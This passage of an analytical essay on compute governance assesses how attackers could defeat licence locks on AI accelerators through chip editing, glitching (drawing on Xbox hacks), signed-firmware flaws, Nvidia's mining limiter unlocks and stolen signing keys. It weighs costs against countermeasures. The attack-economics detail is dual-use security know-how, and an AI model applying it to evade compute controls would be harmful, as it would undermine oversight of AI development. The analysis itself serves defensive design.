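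A state could avoid both the labour and the losses by compromising the supply chain. Ansari considers this a more serious threat than editing finished chips, because a backdoor inserted during design, packaging or manufacturing affects a whole production run. This would be a class break, and Petrie proposes countering it by auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips to check that they match it.

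### What repair workshops can and can't do

Skilled workers already take apart hundreds of accelerators a month. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small Chinese companies specialized in repairing Nvidia AI chips that US rules barred from sale in China. One company in Shenzhen repaired up to 500 a month and had a room for 256 servers where it could test its work under data-center conditions. Another could repair up to 200 a month. Repairs usually cost 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per chip (about $1,400 to $2,800). At 500 a month, one workshop would need 20 months to handle 10,000 chips.

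Other workshops rebuild gaming cards for AI work. Nvidia's RTX 4090 came with 24 gigabytes of memory, and rebuilders move its processor to a new circuit board with 48 gigabytes. This is closer to what a cluster attacker would have to do, because the rebuilder starts with a working processor and loses money if it breaks.

These businesses show that customers will pay a few thousand dollars per accelerator for skilled manual work, which is more than jonathan h's estimated cost of an edit. They also show that removing accelerators from servers, repairing their boards and testing them at full load need not delay a large operation.

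Such repairs are weak evidence that anyone could edit the silicon in similar numbers. A repairer replaces parts and remakes solder joints, which are roughly a millimetre apart. The wires in an accelerator are tens of thousands of times closer together. Soldering tools cost far less than a focused ion beam (FIB) system, and a worker can usually reheat a bad joint and try again. A bad cut among the transistors is often permanent. If the processor has failed, a workshop can only replace it with one from another card.

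An attacker also risks more money than a repair customer. A customer who sends a dead H100 to Shenzhen loses little if the repair fails, but an attacker puts a working $30,000 chip at risk with every edit. Even if the workshops published their success rates, an attacker still wouldn't know how often an edit breaks working hardware, because the rates would only cover repairs of broken hardware.

Repairers are a much more direct threat to a lock that depends on a separate part of the circuit board. Replacing or rewiring that part would be similar to the work they already do, cost about the same, and pose little risk to the processor. The difficulty of editing silicon protects a lock only if the lock is in the same silicon as the circuits it controls, or inside an enclosure that detects tampering.

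## Glitching

An attacker who can't reliably rewire thousands of chips may be able to cause errors in their licence checks instead. Glitching means disturbing a chip's voltage, clock or circuits for an instant. Unlike a FIB edit, it doesn't alter the silicon, so a chip that survives can still run at full speed.

Glitches work because a chip depends on precise timing. Between one clock tick and the next, signals pass through a chain of circuits, and at the tick the chip records whatever values have arrived. A dip in voltage slows the signals, and an extra, early tick gives them less time, so either may cause the chip to record a wrong value. Most wrong values crash the chip or have no effect, but occasionally one makes a processor skip an instruction or treat a failed comparison as a match. A chip with no valid licence might then keep running as if it had one, even if its software has no bugs.

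### Methods and equipment costs

*SoK* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) surveys the main methods. Voltage and clock glitches are cheap and produce the same kinds of fault, but they usually disturb the whole chip. An electromagnetic glitch disturbs one area using a coil held close to the chip, and it doesn't require modifying the circuit board. A laser can change a single chosen bit, but the attacker has to open the chip's packaging first.

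The table gives the survey's estimates. The last column is the equipment cost multiplied by 16,000, the number of chips Meta used to train Llama 3. At $30,000 each, those chips would cost $480 million.

| Method | Equipment cost | Success per try | One set of equipment for each of 16,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock | $50 to $600 | 1.4% | $0.8 million to $9.6 million |
| Electromagnetic | $4,000 to over $10,000 | About 2% | $64 million to over $160 million |
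| Laser | $500 to over $50,000 | Close to 100% | $8 million to over $800 million |

The success rates come from single experiments on different targets, so they are poor predictors of success on another chip. The survey also cites clock glitches that worked 75 percent of the time under the best conditions, and others that worked every time on a chip the researchers had studied closely. Equipment costs also vary widely. The first laser attack, in 2002, used a $30 second-hand flashgun and an $8 laser pointer and caused random faults, while other researchers used a million-dollar X-ray beam to hit one transistor.

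None of these attacks targeted an accelerator, but small features don't prevent glitching. Ledger, which makes secure devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, used an electromagnetic glitch against a MediaTek phone chip made on a 4-nanometre process, about as fine as those used for leading accelerators. According to Liu and colleagues, a fast clock can make glitching easier, and having several cores check one another is only a partial defence.

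An accelerator's power supply may be harder to disturb than a phone's. A 700-watt chip running at around one volt draws about 700 amps, and the components that steady such a large current would also absorb a small disturbance. This protects the licence check only if the check runs on that supply.

### The Xbox 360 and the Xbox One

The best-known consumer case is Microsoft's Xbox 360, which checks at each start that its software is genuine. In August 2011 a hacker called GliGli released a way to run any software on it. A small added chip disturbs the processor during the check, which sometimes makes the console accept software it should reject. Hackaday's *Run unsigned code on any Xbox* (2011) reported that the method worked on every model.

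The added chip also slows the processor for a moment. Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, the original write-up, gives clock figures for the older models that imply a slowdown of about 128 times. Each step then takes longer, so the right moment is much easier to hit. PT SWARM's *Xbox 360 security in details* explains that the slowdown makes the glitch more precise and more likely to succeed. The processor then returns to its normal speed, so the owner loses no performance.

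A governed chip could refuse to check a licence while its clock is abnormally slow. Power caps make it hard to set strict limits on clock speed while a chip is working, but an honest owner has no reason to run a chip at 1 percent of its normal speed while it starts up. To detect the slowdown, the chip would need a second clock that the owner can't control.

The Xbox 360 glitch succeeds on about 25 percent of tries. After a failure, the console restarts and tries again. An unmodified console gives up after five failed starts, but GliGli's version keeps trying indefinitely. Free60 reports that most consoles started within 30 seconds, though some took a few minutes. This suggests that each try took about five seconds, since 82 percent of consoles would then start within 30 seconds.

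The Xbox One, released in 2013, lasted much longer. Tony Chen, a security engineer at Microsoft, gave a talk in 2019 on how his team had protected it, according to Pure Xbox's *The day has finally arrived* (2026). In 2026, about 12 years after the console's release, the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed that he had broken the original model with two successive voltage glitches.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the success rate of each glitch at about 1 percent, so both succeed in about one start in 10,000. Finding settings that worked even this often took millions of trial runs. Microsoft's defences included random delays, which make it harder to time a glitch, and a start-up program with only about 19 kilobytes of code. Gaasedelen managed to tune two glitches together, although Liu and colleagues had reported a general view that tuning several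 was too complex to be practical. Schneier (2026) notes in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* that Microsoft can't fix the flaw in existing consoles because the code is permanently part of the chip.

Protection that lasted twelve years would be enough for an accelerator, which would be obsolete by then. But the people attacking the Xbox One were hobbyists and independent researchers. A group that wanted a $480 million cluster could pay a whole team and run the trials on many chips at once. A million five-second trials would take 58 days on one chip, but only 14 hours on 100 chips.

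### How often the attacker needs a glitch

Some glitches have to work only once on each chip. In *Unlimited Results* (Abdellatif 2022), a single electromagnetic fault was enough to read the secrets stored on an ESP32, a cheap wireless microcontroller. The success rate was about 0.6 percent. The manufacturer, Espressif, released a version with protection against glitching, but Delvaux (2024) bypassed all its security features with one electromagnetic glitch. The survey's 2 percent success rate comes from that attack.

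An attacker who wants to extract a secret, such as a key, can succeed even if the glitch rarely works or permanently disables the chip. One set of equipment can glitch many chips in turn, and a cluster running on extracted keys would not contain any glitching hardware. One key would unlock multiple chips only if they share it.

Lasers suit this kind of attack best. Plin (2026), in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, recovered a 128-bit test secret from an improved version of the RP2350, the Raspberry Pi microcontroller whose antifuse memory Zonenberg and colleagues had read. The laser re-enabled a debugging feature that the chip's settings had permanently disabled. The setup cost about $250,000, and preparing the chip was destructive. Plin also spent about 55 hours photographing the working chip's faint light to find where to aim. The attack worked on one chip, and its effect lasted only until a full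 reset.

A laser would be much less useful for keeping a cluster running. The attacker would need to reach the back of the silicon at every reset, but an accelerator's cooling system sits there. Each chip would also need its own laser, or technicians would have to carry chips to a shared one.

The Xbox attacks must succeed every time the console starts, so the glitching equipment has to stay on each board. In practice, this means using cheap voltage or clock devices. Attackers face a similar problem if offline licensing is implemented in firmware, because they need a glitch whenever the licence runs out. With Petrie's sample licence, that is every 7.7 days of continuous use.

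### Retrying on thousands of chips at once

A low success rate seems as if it should stop a cluster attacker. If each start works 25 percent of the time, the chance that 16,000 chips all start on the first try is effectively zero. But chips that succeed can wait for the others. If each try succeeds with probability $p$ and failures do no harm, the expected number of chips still waiting after $k$ tries is

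$$16{,}000 \times (1-p)^k.$$

If each glitch attempt takes five seconds and succeeds 25 percent of the time, about 500 of a cluster's 16,000 chips still need a successful glitch after one minute. After three minutes, or 36 attempts, the expected number remaining is about 0.5, so the whole cluster is probably running. Doubling the cluster to 32,000 chips adds only about 12 seconds.

An accelerator in a server might take longer than a console to restart, so the table also gives results for one-minute tries.

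| Success per try | Five-second tries: average chip | Five-second tries: all 16,000 | One-minute tries: average chip | One-minute tries: all 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20 seconds | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | 36 minutes |
| 1% | 8 minutes | 1.4 hours | 1.7 hours | 17 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14 hours | 6 days | 7 days | 71 days |

Liu and colleagues similarly argue that, for a single device, the average time to success is more informative than the success rate. An attack that works 1 percent of the time and allows ten tries a minute takes ten minutes on average to succeed, while one that works 0.1 percent of the time but allows 1,000 tries a minute takes one minute.

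Even the Xbox One's success rate would not necessarily stop a cluster attacker, because a cluster rarely has to restart all its chips at once. GPU faults interrupted Llama 3's training about five times a day. Suppose each fault forced an eight-chip server to restart, and each attempt to glitch a chip took five seconds and succeeded one time in 10,000. All eight chips would be running again after about 38 hours on average, so about eight servers would be down at any time. Meta's cluster had about 2,000 servers, so the attacker could cover this with spares. But recovering from a power cut to the whole site would take six days.

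Some chips may be harder to glitch than others, and these would delay the cluster's start. Free60 reports that the success rate on the Xbox 360 seemed to depend on the software the owner wanted to run, and ConsoleMods Wiki's *RGH* says the right timing varies between consoles. If glitching worked on only 2 percent of tries for 5 percent of the 16,000 chips, the cluster would take about 30 minutes to start instead of three. The attacker could also discard those chips.

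Checking licences more often doesn't help much either. If the cluster needs three minutes for each renewal, renewing every 7.7 days takes up about 0.03 percent of its time. For renewals to take up 10 percent, the chips would have to renew every 27 minutes, which would also burden honest owners.

### Many circuits on each chip

Retrying is much less effective if each chip has many separate locks. Petrie argues that glitches against a single mechanism are usually unreliable, and that scattered security blocks would force an attacker to glitch thousands of separate circuits. How well this defence works depends on what happens after a failed glitch.

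Suppose an attacker has to glitch 1,000 circuits on each chip one after another, again with a 25 percent success rate and each try taking five seconds. Each circuit takes four tries on average, so a chip takes about 4,000 tries, or 5.6 hours. The total varies little from chip to chip because it is the sum of so many tries, so the slowest of 16,000 chips would finish after about 6.2 hours.

If the chips can't compute during renewal, a cluster that renewed its licences after every 7.7 days of running would lose about 3 percent of its time. Petrie's calculations for the scattered design assume one or two licences a day, which would raise the loss to about 20 percent with daily licences and 34 percent with two a day. With 10,000 circuits and daily licences, the cluster would run less than a third of the time. These losses would slow attackers down, but some would accept them.

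The result changes completely if one failure undoes all the earlier successes. The attacker then needs $n$ successes in a row, and the expected number of tries is

$$\frac{p^{-n} - 1}{1 - p}.$$

For 1,000 circuits and a 25 percent success rate, this is a number with about 600 digits. No amount of equipment would help.

A near-perfect glitch could still succeed. At 99 percent success per circuit, the expected time to attack each chip is 134 days. At 99.9 percent it falls to about 2.4 hours, because more than a third of attempts would get past all 1,000 circuits. In the survey, only lasers and clock glitches timed precisely on well-studied chips come close to these rates. At every renewal, the attacker would have to aim a laser at 1,000 places on each chip, or time a clock glitch exactly for each of the 1,000 checks.

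Petrie's design already resets each block's usage allowance to zero when the chip powers on, so a glitch that crashes the chip and forces a restart wipes out every allowance the attacker has gained. The attacker fails about 3,000 times at each renewal, so they have a reasonable chance of finishing only if fewer than about one failure in 3,000 crashes the chip. On the Xbox 360, every failed try ended in a restart. The 5.6-hour estimate assumes that failures are harmless, so it is probably far too favourable to the attacker.

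An attacker would not have to glitch the circuits one at a time if a single pulse could disturb all of them, and a voltage glitch reaches the whole chip. If every block ran its check at the same moment, and each pulse succeeded on a random 25 percent of the blocks still locked, all 1,000 would be unlocked after about 26 pulses, or a little over two minutes. Petrie therefore proposes that the blocks run their checks at random times. The Xbox One also used random delays, and Gaasedelen still got past them, but he needed only two successful glitches.

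### Making failures costly

Attackers can easily retry a glitch only while failures are harmless. The simplest way to change this is to make the chip wait after a failed check. With a one-hour wait and a 25 percent success rate, 16,000 chips would take about 36 hours to start. With a 1 percent success rate, they would take about six weeks. Honest owners would notice the wait only when something had gone wrong with a licence. However, Liu and colleagues point out that software countermeasures can themselves be attacked, so an attacker might be able to skip the wait with another glitch.

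A stronger defence is to lock the chip permanently after a certain number of failures. If Xbox 360s had locked permanently after five failures, about 24 percent of modified consoles would have been lost at the first start. An attacker running a cluster would lose the same share of the remaining chips at each full restart, leaving about 7 percent working after ten restarts. An honest owner who carelessly loaded the wrong licence five times could also lose a chip, unless the chip could distinguish a missing or outdated licence from signs of an attack.

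Glitch detectors are small circuits meant to detect abnormal voltages, clock signals or other disturbances. Petrie suggests building them into the security blocks, where they would reset the usage allowance if they detected an attack. A detector that only restarts the chip is much less effective, because the attacker can try again.

Glitch detectors can miss attacks. Plin's attack on the RP2350 worked with the chip's detectors at maximum sensitivity. Detectors can also raise false alarms. Anderson explains in *Tamper Resistance* that designers of tamper alarms have to trade false alarms against missed attacks, and that sudden changes in the power supply are one source of trouble. In synchronous training, thousands of accelerators start and stop work together, so their power draw can change sharply many times an hour.

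The need for reliability at scale therefore also limits the defender. If each chip had one false alarm a year, a cluster of 16,000 would have one every 33 minutes. Llama 3's training was interrupted, for any reason, every 2.8 hours. For false alarms to add no more than 10 percent to that rate, each chip could have only one about every 50 years, and with 1,000 detectors on a chip, each detector could have only one about every 50,000 years. A chipmaker might meet this standard by having the chip act only when several detectors respond together, but a laser that disturbs one small spot would then be harder to catch.

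Glitching can also damage a chip without any action by the defender. Giller (2015), in *Implementing Electrical Glitching Attacks*, warned that raising the voltage is simple but can easily damage the target. Zhang and Lu (2026) still list hardware damage among the main drawbacks of glitching, along with low success rates. Plin notes that a strong laser pulse can leave a chip unresponsive.

The risk of damage matters far more when the success rate is low. Suppose one try in 10,000 destroys the chip. At a 25 percent success rate, starting all 16,000 chips would take about 64,000 tries and destroy about six chips. At the Xbox One's success rate, each try would be as likely to destroy the chip as to start it, so the attacker would lose about half the cluster at each full start. Even if only one try in 100,000 destroyed the chip, the attacker would lose about 9 percent of the cluster at each full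 start.

### Fitting the hardware and keeping it working

An attacker who needs to glitch a chip every time it starts has to fit a device to every board. Fitting one takes a hobbyist an afternoon, though ConsoleMods Wiki warns that the work can ruin an Xbox 360 and advises owners without soldering experience to have someone else do it. If fitting and testing a device took two hours for each accelerator, 16,000 accelerators would take 32,000 hours, or 16 technicians for a year. At $50 an hour, this would cost $1.6 million, about a third of a percent of the price of the chips. Even at the prices Chinese workshops charge to repair accelerators, the work would add only 5 to 9 percent to that price.

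Tuning might take longer than soldering if the settings that work on one chip don't work on the next. Software is reducing this work. *GlitchLab* (2026) tested two automated methods of finding good settings on three boards. Both found a working fault in every run, and one could reproduce its faults 7.3 to 21 times more often than the other under matched conditions. The experiments used laboratory targets, but an attacker could run this kind of search on thousands of boards without a technician watching each one.

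The added hardware can also fail. If each device failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 16,000 would lose about nine a day, nearly twice the rate of GPU faults that Meta recorded. A running chip might not be affected, because the device acts only at starts or renewals. The attacker would find out at the next restart and could replace the device for a few hundred dollars without losing the chip.

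A glitch might also have effects the attacker didn't intend. Voltage and clock glitches disturb a large part of the chip, so a chip that accepts an invalid licence may have loaded another wrong value at the same time. It might then compute incorrectly until its next restart. The attacker could test each chip after it starts and restart any that fail, but tests miss many of the faults that cause silent errors. Discarding a few bad chips wouldn't solve the problem, because the error would probably go away at the next start and a different chip might have one instead.

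## Modified firmware and copied unlocks

An attacker who edits or glitches chips has to repeat at least part of the work on each one. A class break, such as a software flaw or a stolen key, doesn't require this repetition. The argument that scale limits attackers rests on the assumption that no class break is available, which past cases only partly support.

### What a signature proves

Firmware controls much of what an accelerator does, including its clock speeds and, in Petrie's 2024 design, the licence check. An owner who could install different firmware could remove the check. Manufacturers prevent this by signing their firmware, much as the regulator signs licences. If anyone changes one bit of the file, the signature no longer matches, and only someone with the manufacturer's private key can make a new one that does.

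The secure boot code that checks the signature must be permanently built into the chip, because an attacker who could replace it could remove the check. A mistake in that code therefore cannot be fixed in chips already made, as Microsoft found with the Xbox One.

A valid signature proves that the manufacturer released the firmware and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the firmware is free of flaws. An old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it. Rollback protection prevents this by keeping a counter on the chip that can only go up, often in eFuses. The chip refuses any firmware with a version number below the counter. When the manufacturer fixes a flaw, it gives the new release a higher number and has the counter raised to match.

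The counter protects a chip only if someone has raised it on that chip. Petrie suggests raising it in the factory for new chips and asking owners of older ones to raise it when they install the update. A regulator would then want a signed report from each chip showing that the counter had gone up. Petrie also notes that Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists secure boot, rollback protection and key revocation, which makes a chip stop trusting a compromised key.

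An attacker cannot realistically break the cryptography, so they must rely on theft or exploit a mistake in either the code that checks signatures or a release that the manufacturer has already signed.

### Why scale makes a class break more valuable

Suppose finding a flaw and turning it into a dependable tool costs $10 million. That comes to $625,000 per chip if the attacker uses it on 16 chips, or about 21 times the price of a $30,000 chip. The cost per chip falls to about $4,900 for 2,048 chips, $625 for 16,000, and $100 for 100,000.

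The attacker also avoids most of the losses that come with per-chip attacks. Installing firmware doesn't physically alter the chip, so nearly every chip survives. Skipping a licence check leaves a chip with slightly less work, so the modification need not slow it down. Because every chip runs the same modified code, the attack doesn't create stragglers, and a bug fix for one chip works on all of them.

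The savings from a class break limit what an attacker would pay for one. Plausible losses from a per-chip attack raise the cost of one full-speed chip's worth of output from $30,000 to about $42,500, and a class break would save nearly all of the extra $12,500. Someone who wanted 10,000 chips could therefore pay up to about $125 million for a class break, and someone who wanted 100,000 could pay up to $1.25 billion. Although the need for thousands of chips makes editing them one by one less attractive, it makes a software flaw more attractive in direct proportion to the size of the cluster.

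### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The closest precedent for a lock on a graphics chip's performance is a limiter that Nvidia introduced in 2021. Until September 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by having graphics cards repeat a particular calculation as fast as possible. The speed, called the hash rate, is measured in millions of calculations a second (MH/s). These miners were buying up cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers.

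In *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) announced for Nvidia that the drivers for its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by around 50 percent. Nvidia offered professional miners a separate product line without display outputs. Like cluster attackers, these miners wanted many cards and cared about output per dollar, and at half speed they needed twice as many RTX 3060s for the same output.

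Nvidia was confident in the lock. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, a company representative described a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware, and said owners would be unable to go back to an older driver.

The RTX 3060 went on sale on 25 February 2021, and Nvidia itself broke the card's mining lock within three weeks. It sent developers and Windows testers a trial driver, version 470.05, that lacked the complete limiter. KitGuru reported that the card reached its full rate of about 48.5 MH/s with this driver, and that miners were already sharing copies after Nvidia withdrew it. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. The driver had no expiry date, and nobody could recall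 the copies.

The driver helped large buyers less than small ones because it ran on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. Other checks also kept working, including one that detected the narrow data connections common in mining machines. A class break that works only on some set-ups is less useful to someone who needs to run thousands of cards as economically as possible.

Nvidia responded with a form of rollback protection. In *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, Smith (2021) reported that cards shipping from mid-May would refuse drivers released before version 466.27. Smith guessed that Nvidia had blown eFuses so that new chips would reject older card firmware, and that the newer firmware then rejected the flawed driver. Nvidia develops several series of drivers in parallel, so the flawed driver had a higher version number than the repaired one, and a rule that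 favored higher numbers would have selected the flawed driver.

The repair did not affect the cards Nvidia had already shipped, about eleven weeks' worth. When Nvidia extended the limiter, under the name Lite Hash Rate, to its RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti, the lower rate also applied only to newly made cards, according to Wuebbling's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*.

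#### From partial to full unlocking

Outside developers then tried to get around the limiter with their mining software. 2Miners, a service that pools miners' work, tested successive versions of one program, NBMiner, on the RTX 3080 Ti. The last column of the table shows how many limited cards a miner needed to match one card at full speed.

| Available from | Software | Hash rate (MH/s) | Share of full speed | Cards needed |
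|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | No unlock | 64 | 55% | 1.8 |
| 15 August 2021 | NBMiner 39.0 | 77–78 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 24 November 2021 | NBMiner 40.1 | 83–85 | 72% | 1.4 |
| 8 May 2022 | NBMiner 41.0 | 115–118 | 100% | 1.0 |

NiceHash, a marketplace for mining power, reached similar results with its own program. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports a 70 percent unlock in August 2021 and later a complete unlock, independently verified by a team at Benchmark.pl, for all but two of the limited cards. Those two used a newer version of the limiter that Nvidia introduced in 2022. NiceHash soon unlocked them to 90 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

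Miners could download each unlock, so a miner with 1,000 cards needed no more research than a miner with one. The unlocks also seem to have been stable. In 2Miners's tests of the full unlock on Windows, three machines with two cards each ran for 22 to 28 hours, and the first machine's log showed no sign of the limiter returning. The program also worked in a five-hour test on a Linux-based mining system. These tests were much shorter than a training run, and the cards worked independently, so they don't show how a synchronised cluster would behave. The developers later released a more stable version, which suggests that the original had some faults.

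The limiter did delay miners. If a miner had bought an RTX 3080 Ti at the start of June 2021 and installed each version of NBMiner the day it appeared, the card would have done about 76 percent of the mining it could have done without the limiter by 15 September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using graphics cards. The limiter therefore raised the card's cost per unit of mining by about 30 percent. Full unlocking took eleven months, which left only four months of Ethereum mining.

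Nvidia stopped enforcing the limiter the following month. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* reports that miners could by then mostly, if not entirely, get around it. Some miners hadn't needed to unlock their cards, because they could use the full capacity by mining Ethereum and a second currency at the same time.

That last trick worked because the limiter allowed full speed unless it detected Ethereum mining, so an attacker only had to hide the mining from it. An offline licence doesn't have this weakness, because the chip stops whatever the owner is running. Petrie expects offline licensing to be simpler to build than the mining limiter, because the chip doesn't have to tell one kind of work from another. But the driver mistake would have defeated either design. If the manufacturer leaves the licence check out of one signed release,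 every chip that can load that release can run without the check.

### Custom firmware on Bitcoin machines

Bitcoin miners run machines whose chips do only one calculation, and they do so on a larger scale than anyone runs AI accelerators. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) gives an example in which controlling a majority of the network would take about 1.74 million modern machines drawing 3.5 kilowatts each, or 6.1 gigawatts in total.

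A few manufacturers supply these machines. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 49 firms with 48 percent of Bitcoin's computing power and found that the largest manufacturer had 82 percent of the market. D-Central, which sells mining equipment, describes the standard firmware from Bitmain, the dominant maker, as closed and locked. Other companies still sell replacements for it, and the surveyed miners used a mixture of standard, third-party and in-house firmware.

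One replacement firmware, LuxOS, runs on machines that together draw more than a gigawatt and produce 40 exahashes (quintillions of calculations) a second, according to Hashrate Index's *Top 5 Bitcoin Mining Firmware for 2026*. At 3.5 kilowatts each, a gigawatt powers about 285,000 machines. The Bitcoin network averaged about 1,035 exahashes a second in September 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Mining Report* (2025), so machines running LuxOS produced roughly 4 percent of the total. D-Central calls a rival, VNish, the most widely deployed replacement. If that is right, the two together account for about 8 percent or more.

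Luxor, which sells LuxOS, also owns Hashrate Index, the source of the LuxOS figures. Even if the true figures are half as large, the firmware runs on more machines than there are accelerators in all but the very largest AI clusters. Firmware vendors have also made it easy to modify each additional machine. Spark's *Bitcoin Mining OS Comparison* describes tools that find the machines on an operator's network and install or update their firmware in bulk.

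Modified firmware can make hardware more productive than the manufacturer's firmware does by adjusting the voltage and clock speed of individual chips, which standard firmware often doesn't allow. LearnBitcoin's *Proprietary Mining Firmware* says gains of 10 to 20 percent in work per unit of electricity are common, but gives no source. In Hashrate Index's *2025 Bitcoin Mining Year in Review*, Luxor claims nearly 8 percent more profit than with standard operation. Some caution is sensible with these figures, which measure efficiency and profit rather than speed.

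The profit came partly from overclocking machines, or running them above their normal speed, when electricity was free or nearly free. Hashrate Index counted 2,769 periods when the price was zero or below, and attributed $2.1 million in extra revenue, a gain of 8.6 percent, to overclocking during those periods. An attacker with full control of an accelerator's firmware might use similar tuning to even out chips that another attack had left running at different speeds.

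Reliability is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have published independent failure rates for machines with replacement firmware. Luxor reports higher uptime, but the gain it describes came from slowing machines when power was expensive instead of switching them off, so it isn't evidence of how often the hardware broke. The best evidence is that commercial operators have kept buying such firmware since at least 2018, when the BraiinsOS project began, and they would probably have stopped if it often ruined machines.

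Failures also matter less in mining. Each machine works on its own, so when one crashes, the owner loses only that machine's output. A flaw in modified accelerator firmware that crashed one chip in 10,000 each hour would barely affect a mining farm, but it would stop a synchronous training run on 16,000 chips more than once an hour. An attacker training a large model would need much better firmware than these companies had to write, though the attacker could also afford to spend much more on testing it.

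### Nouveau and the missing firmware

Signature checks on firmware have also held up for years. Nouveau is an open-source driver for Nvidia graphics cards that volunteers developed largely by studying how the cards behave. Starting with some of the cards Nvidia launched in 2014, the chip accepts the firmware that manages its power and clock speed only if Nvidia has signed it. Nvidia gave the project signed firmware for basic graphics functions, but not the firmware needed to raise the clock speed on these desktop cards.

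Under Nouveau, cards from that generation and the next worked but ran slowly, because they stayed at their low startup clock speeds. The volunteers understood the hardware well, but they couldn't sign their own firmware. Newer cards could run faster only because Nvidia itself published signed firmware that manages their clocks. Linux gained support for using that firmware with Nouveau in January 2024.

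If chips without authorised firmware ran at a quarter of their rated speed, an attacker would need four times as many to get the same performance, and the argument from scale depends on outcomes like this.

The Nouveau case is limited evidence, for two reasons. Anyone who wanted full speed could install Nvidia's own driver for free, so nobody had a financial reason to defeat the signature check. Nouveau's developers also wanted code that Linux distributors could lawfully include, which ruled out using stolen keys or leaked material. A state that wanted 10,000 accelerators would have no such easy alternative and would be willing to use stolen keys or leaked material.

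Nvidia's mining limiter let a card run at full speed until it detected mining, so an attacker could defeat it by preventing the detection. The cards that Nouveau struggled with start at a low clock speed that only authorised firmware can raise, so an attacker gains nothing by merely disabling something. A designer could put attackers on governed chips in the same position by requiring a valid licence to leave the lowest clock speed.

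### Stolen keys

An attacker who steals the right signing key doesn't need to find a flaw. On 23 February 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and, according to Threatpost, took a terabyte of data, including hardware schematics, firmware, drivers and password hashes for more than 71,000 employees.

Venafi quotes Lapsus$ demanding that Nvidia issue a firmware update removing the mining limiter from every 30-series card, and threatening to publish a folder of hardware files if Nvidia refused. Lapsus$ was trying to get a class break through extortion. A manufacturer that can sign firmware for its chips can unlock all of them at once, so an attacker can pressure the company's managers instead of attacking the chips. A government with power over the manufacturer could make the same demand.

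The stolen data included two certificates that Nvidia used to sign software for Windows. According to Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security*, both had expired but still made malicious programs look genuine. TechTarget's *Hackers using stolen Nvidia certificates to sign malware* reported that researchers soon found malware carrying Nvidia's signature.

Those certificates satisfied a check by Windows, which is separate from a graphics chip's check of its own firmware, so their theft didn't by itself unlock any cards. The full unlocks of the mining limiter appeared about ten weeks later. The leaked files could have helped, but two groups of developers had already reached about 70 percent before the break-in.

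As the expired certificates show, an expiry date is useful only if the device checking the certificate enforces it. A governed chip without a trustworthy clock can't tell whether a date has passed, so a defender has to revoke the key through an update.

What a thief gains depends on which key it is.

| Stolen key | What the thief can do | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's licence key | Issue valid licences | Every chip that trusts the key |
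| Manufacturer's firmware key | Sign firmware with no licence check | Every chip that trusts the key |
| One chip's private key | Forge that chip's reports | One, if the design is sound |

With either of the signing keys in the table, an attacker would lose no speed and ruin no chips. Outsiders could steal a key, and Petrie notes that an employee of the manufacturer could also insert a backdoor or create a modified release.

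For the licence key, Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. Suppose each of three regulators has a 5 percent chance of losing its key during a chip's working life, and the losses are independent. The chance of a break would be about 14 percent if any one signature were enough, but about 0.7 percent if the chip needed two. This advantage would disappear if all three relied on the same employee or the same faulty software, so the regulators would have to store their keys in different ways.

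An attacker can sometimes use secrets taken from one machine to authenticate others, and so may need to slow or damage only that machine. A regulator can make this harder by giving each chip its own key and looking for any identity that appears in several places at once.

### What the defender can do about a class break

Per-chip licences prevent copying only if a chip's identity is difficult to change. They do not protect against someone who holds the regulator's key and can issue a licence for every chip, or against firmware that never checks for a licence.

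Defenders can limit how many chips a stolen key unlocks by giving each batch its own key. Suppose a manufacturer has made two million chips of one type in batches of 10,000. A thief with one key could then unlock at most half a percent of them. If smugglers had gathered 10,000 chips at random from the whole production, the key would work on only about 50.

Buyers don't gather chips at random, though, so a consignment of 10,000 might come from one batch and share one key. To prevent this, the manufacturer would have to make batches much smaller than a useful cluster or mix batches in each shipment. The regulator would also have to store the keys separately, because a thief who found all 200 together could compromise every batch. Batch keys don't protect against a flaw in code that every batch runs.

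Designers can also keep the lock out of firmware. Ansari compares three designs for on-chip metering. The one that reuses existing performance counters would be the cheapest to build, but Ansari judges it the weakest against a hostile owner because firmware can reach the counters. Petrie's later design hard-wires a public key into each security block, so modified firmware can't replace the key.

Attackers can't change a key that is hard-wired into the chip, but if someone stole the regulator's matching private key, the regulator couldn't tell existing chips to trust a new one. Hard-wired keys would also be awkward to vary by batch, since every chip made with the same masks contains the same data. The manufacturer could instead write the keys into fuses after production. Designers have to choose between a lock that nobody can alter, even to fix a serious mistake, and one that the defender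 can repair but an attacker may also be able to change.

The usual repair for a firmware lock is a new release with a higher version counter. This works well on chips that haven't left the factory and on chips whose owners cooperate. Petrie suggests encouraging updates by making them a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These incentives don't work on smugglers, who have no warranty or lawful future purchases to protect.

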